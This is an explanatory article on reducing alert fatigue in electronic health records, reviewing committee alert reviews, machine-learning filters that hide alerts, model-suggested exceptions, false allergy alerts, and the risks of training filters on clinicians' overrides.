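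In two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They modified 42, turned off 10 and left 32 unchanged. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%, but 40,813 of that drop came from one unnecessary alert about chronic care management. The other changes cut firings by about 6%.

McCoy and colleagues call each avoided firing a "click busted", although more than 90% of the original firings were passive and needed no click. They do not report how many interruptions disappeared, or whether clinicians paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

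*Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records*, by Ng, Kansal and colleagues, reports a much larger change at a Singapore hospital group. Between 2018 and 2021, interruptive alerts fell by 60%, and the share that clinicians acted on rose from 8% to 55%. Removing ignored alerts alone would have raised the share only to 20%. The rest of the rise may have come from better new alerts, as the number of different alerts grew from 54 to 360. The hospitals tracked catheter infections and serious safety events to check whether removing alerts did harm.

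A few alerts often cause a large share of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides. A hospital can find such alerts by counting the overrides for each one. Several of the 11 existed to meet regulatory requirements, though, so a hospital may not be able to remove every alert it finds.

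The main reason to automate is that reviewing alerts takes time and never ends. Clickbusters took its organizers about 120 hours to set up, and some volunteers spent 20 hours or more on their alerts.

### How a filter learns which alerts to hide

An AI filter screens each alert separately instead of changing a rule for everyone, as a committee does. Developers train it much like a sepsis model, but on past alerts labelled as accepted or dismissed. The inputs are facts available before the alert appeared, such as the patient's age, the ward and how often the clinician had accepted earlier alerts. When a rule triggers a new alert, the model estimates the probability that the clinician will act on it, and the software hides the alert if the estimate is below a threshold.

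In early 2019, NYU Langone Health tested such a filter in live use on a reminder about the shingles vaccine. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues describe the test in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020). They set the filter to hide roughly the lower-scoring half of the reminders at scheduled visits, except a patient's first, and switched it on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks.

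| Weekly average | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Reminders that clinicians interacted with | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |

The filter removed 42% of the reminders. Orders fell slightly, which could easily be due to chance, but three weeks of each condition is too little to rule out a drop of 5% or even 10%.

The filter also showed no sign of relieving fatigue. Orders did not rise, as they should have if clinicians had paid more attention to the remaining reminders. A week may be too short to see this effect, since physicians' responses at UCLA depended on how many alerts they had seen in the previous 90 days. The shingles reminder was also a passive display at the side of the screen, so hiding it reduced clutter but not interruptions. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues warn that clinicians might get used to seeing fewer reminders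 and then order fewer vaccines.

There is still little evidence from live use. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that filters that learn prescribers' habits were feasible in single-site studies. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* reports that AI suppressed 29% of potential alerts in routine use, but these came from implanted heart monitors, not the health record.

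### Models that suggest repairs

A model can also suggest changes for people to approve. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used about three million past alerts from Vanderbilt to find situations in which clinicians almost never accepted a particular alert. The software proposed an exception for each situation. One exception would turn off the warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy for patients on the postnatal ward, who have already given birth.

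The software produced 1,727 suggestions that passed the researchers' statistical tests, and the researchers classed 96 of them as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that staff had already made, and clinicians endorsed the other 20 in interviews. The 96 changes would have prevented 9.3% of the alerts. Two administrative reminders accounted for more than 90% of that reduction, one to record that a patient had arrived in bed and the other to complete the list of home medicines.

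These results come only from past data, so they do not show how clinicians would have responded to the remaining alerts. They suggest that a model can find problems sooner than people, since staff made some of the same changes only after 2022. The reduction in alerts might be larger at a hospital that reviews its alerts less thoroughly than Vanderbilt does.

Language models can suggest changes to alerts without learning from clinicians' clicks. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT descriptions of seven alerts from Clickbusters and asked what exceptions or medicines to add. Five experts rated ChatGPT's 36 suggestions and 29 from people, without being told which were which.

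ChatGPT wrote nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions, but on average the experts rated its suggestions less useful than those written by people (2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.5). Only two of ChatGPT's suggestions scored at least 3 for being acceptable without edits. One suggestion included a drug that does not exist, "etanerfigut". The study used GPT-3.5, and newer models would probably do better. The hospital did not implement the suggestions as part of the study.

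ChatGPT was given only the logic of each alert, so it could not learn from careless overrides, but it also had no information about what went wrong on the wards. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to supply some of that information by summarizing the comments clinicians type when they override an alert.

### False allergy alerts

Another approach is to look for evidence that the patient does not need the warning. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug recorded as the allergen, and related drugs triggered the rest.

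In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that 52% to 70% of the alerts might be safe to suppress.

The lower figure is much easier to defend because the other 18% of alerts were for patients who had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and in some cases that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug, so a hospital would need to check for reactions before hiding these alerts. The study also used only past data and didn't suppress any alerts.

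A filter trained on overrides would have been unlikely to detect this pattern, because clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the others. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that many of these overrides may have been automatic.

Hospitals could instead correct the allergy record itself, which would prevent the false alerts. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* notes that someone must then decide whether software may change the record. A wrong correction could be more dangerous than a hidden alert, because other clinicians would no longer see the allergy.

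Some hospitals use AI to generate medication alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a commercial system in live use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older rules, and the alerts were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the last figure is per alert, the total number of changes would have fallen by about 90%, which would be good only if most of the lost changes were unnecessary.

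### What a filter must achieve

Suppose a hospital's rules produce 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are useful, and clinicians act on 20 of the useful ones. A filter removes 600 alerts, including five useful ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 400 |
| Useful alerts shown | 100 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are useful | 10% | about 24% |
| Useful alerts acted on if clinicians still respond to 20% | 20 | 19 |
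| Response to useful alerts needed to act on 20 | 20% | 21.1% |

The filter more than doubles the useful share, but patients lose slightly if clinicians respond exactly as before. To break even, clinicians must act on at least 21.1% of the remaining useful alerts. In general:

response needed = old response / (1 − share of useful alerts hidden)

If the filter hid 30 of the 100 useful alerts, clinicians would have to act on about 29% of the remaining 70. If it hid 50, they would have to act on 40% of the remaining 50.

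A rise from 20% to 21.1% seems achievable. At UCLA, use of the depression display differed by about ten times that much between the physicians most exposed to alerts and the next group, though the difference may have had other causes. Even at the break-even point, clinicians would receive 600 fewer alerts.

The calculation counts every useful alert equally, so it would be misleading if the five hidden ones were the most serious. The response rate can also rise without any change in attention. If clinicians would have dismissed the five hidden alerts anyway, they still act on 20 of the remaining 95, or 21.1%. A filter trained to predict dismissals will tend to hide such alerts. There would be evidence that the filter had relieved fatigue only if clinicians acted on more than 20 useful alerts.

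### When a dismissal counts as proof

The example assumes that someone knows which alerts are useful, but an override log does not record this. Clinicians dismissed 80 of the 100 useful alerts, perhaps because they were tired or had stopped reading. A filter trained on the log would treat all 80 as useless and learn to hide others like them. Worse fatigue would therefore lead the filter to hide a larger number of useful alerts.

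The main flaw in training a filter on overrides is that clinicians override some relevant alerts, which are then labelled useless. The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, so the labels may be fairly good for one kind of alert and very poor for another. If a filter were trained on the responses that Park and colleagues reviewed in Seoul, more than half of the relevant alerts in its training data would be labelled useless.

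The usual measures of a filter's accuracy do not reveal the problem. Liu, McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier model that could have suppressed 54% of medication alerts in past data while hiding only 0.9% of those that clinicians had accepted. The 0.9% figure leaves out useful alerts that clinicians had dismissed. In the example, a filter could hide all 80 of these and still have a perfect score.

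One of the Vanderbilt suggestions clearly had this flaw. It was to hide an urgent alert from clinicians in a behavioural health consultation department, who rarely accepted the alert. The alert was about patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts. The experts rejected the suggestion because a clinician's department does not affect whether the patient is in danger. They thought the low response might be a reason to retrain the staff.

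An automatic filter could have made that change without anyone noticing. The NYU filter gave the most weight to clinicians' own past responses, so doctors who usually ignored the vaccine reminder would tend to see it less often, even though their patients may have needed it most. Once the software hides an alert, the clinician cannot respond to it, so no new data can show that hiding it was a mistake.

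*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a related problem "suppression bias". In the paper's example, 35 of 50 doctors decline to start a recommended heart failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that learned from these overrides would stop recommending the drug, even though the doctors needed help prescribing it.

Researchers at a company called Altitude propose sorting overrides into five types and learning something different from each. For example, an override based on facts missing from the record would lead developers to add those facts, while one caused by a lack of time would not count against the recommendation. This is sensible, but the software would have to infer the type from patterns of behaviour, and the researchers have not yet validated the method. None of the five types clearly covers a clinician who dismissed the alert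 without reading it.

### When silence looks like safety

Filtering also makes the absence of an alert harder to interpret. It no longer necessarily means that no rule found a problem, because the software may have hidden the alert, and the clinician cannot tell the difference.

In the example, 595 of the 600 hidden alerts were useless, so clinicians would have good reason to assume that nothing was wrong when no alert appeared. They might then miss the problems behind the other five alerts more often than they would with no alert system, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment did.

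This risk may grow as the filter improves. Clinicians who don't expect alerts to be useful probably don't find the absence of one reassuring, but they might if the remaining alerts were usually right. As with the suppression rules for deterioration alerts, hiding a warning because staff are already dealing with the problem is safer than hiding it because they ignored the last one.

### Checking what the filter hides

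One way to check an AI filter is to show clinicians a random sample of the alerts it would have hidden. Their responses would provide new evidence for updating the filter and might reveal a sudden change, such as one that follows a new guideline. But tired clinicians might dismiss these alerts too, so independent reviewers should also judge a sample of them using the patients' charts.

The sample has to be fairly large because useful alerts are rare among the hidden ones. If reviewers checked a random 60 of the 600 hidden alerts in the example, they would have about a 41% chance of finding any of the five useful ones. A hospital that hid 600 alerts a week would need about ten weeks of such samples to find five useful alerts. This is too slow for warnings about immediate danger, so the hospital should probably exempt them from the filter.

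Hospitals can also run a new filter in shadow mode and review which alerts it would hide before it hides any. The hospital in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* already tests new alerts silently. McCoy and colleagues recommend making only one or a few changes at a time and keeping earlier versions, so staff can reverse a change that causes problems.

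When a pop-up is hidden, its warning can still be shown in a less disruptive way. One Clickbusters team replaced an interruptive alert about children's high blood pressure with a marker beside the reading. Clinicians often overlook such markers, but a doctor who wants to check can still find the warning.

Pharmacists can also review alerts before doctors see them. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which this raised the share of correct alerts from 20% to 71%. A pharmacist can look at the chart and recognize a serious warning that doctors have been ignoring, whereas a filter trained on their overrides would miss it. But pharmacists can get tired of alerts too, and a pharmacist at UCSF dismissed the second warning about the boy's overdose.
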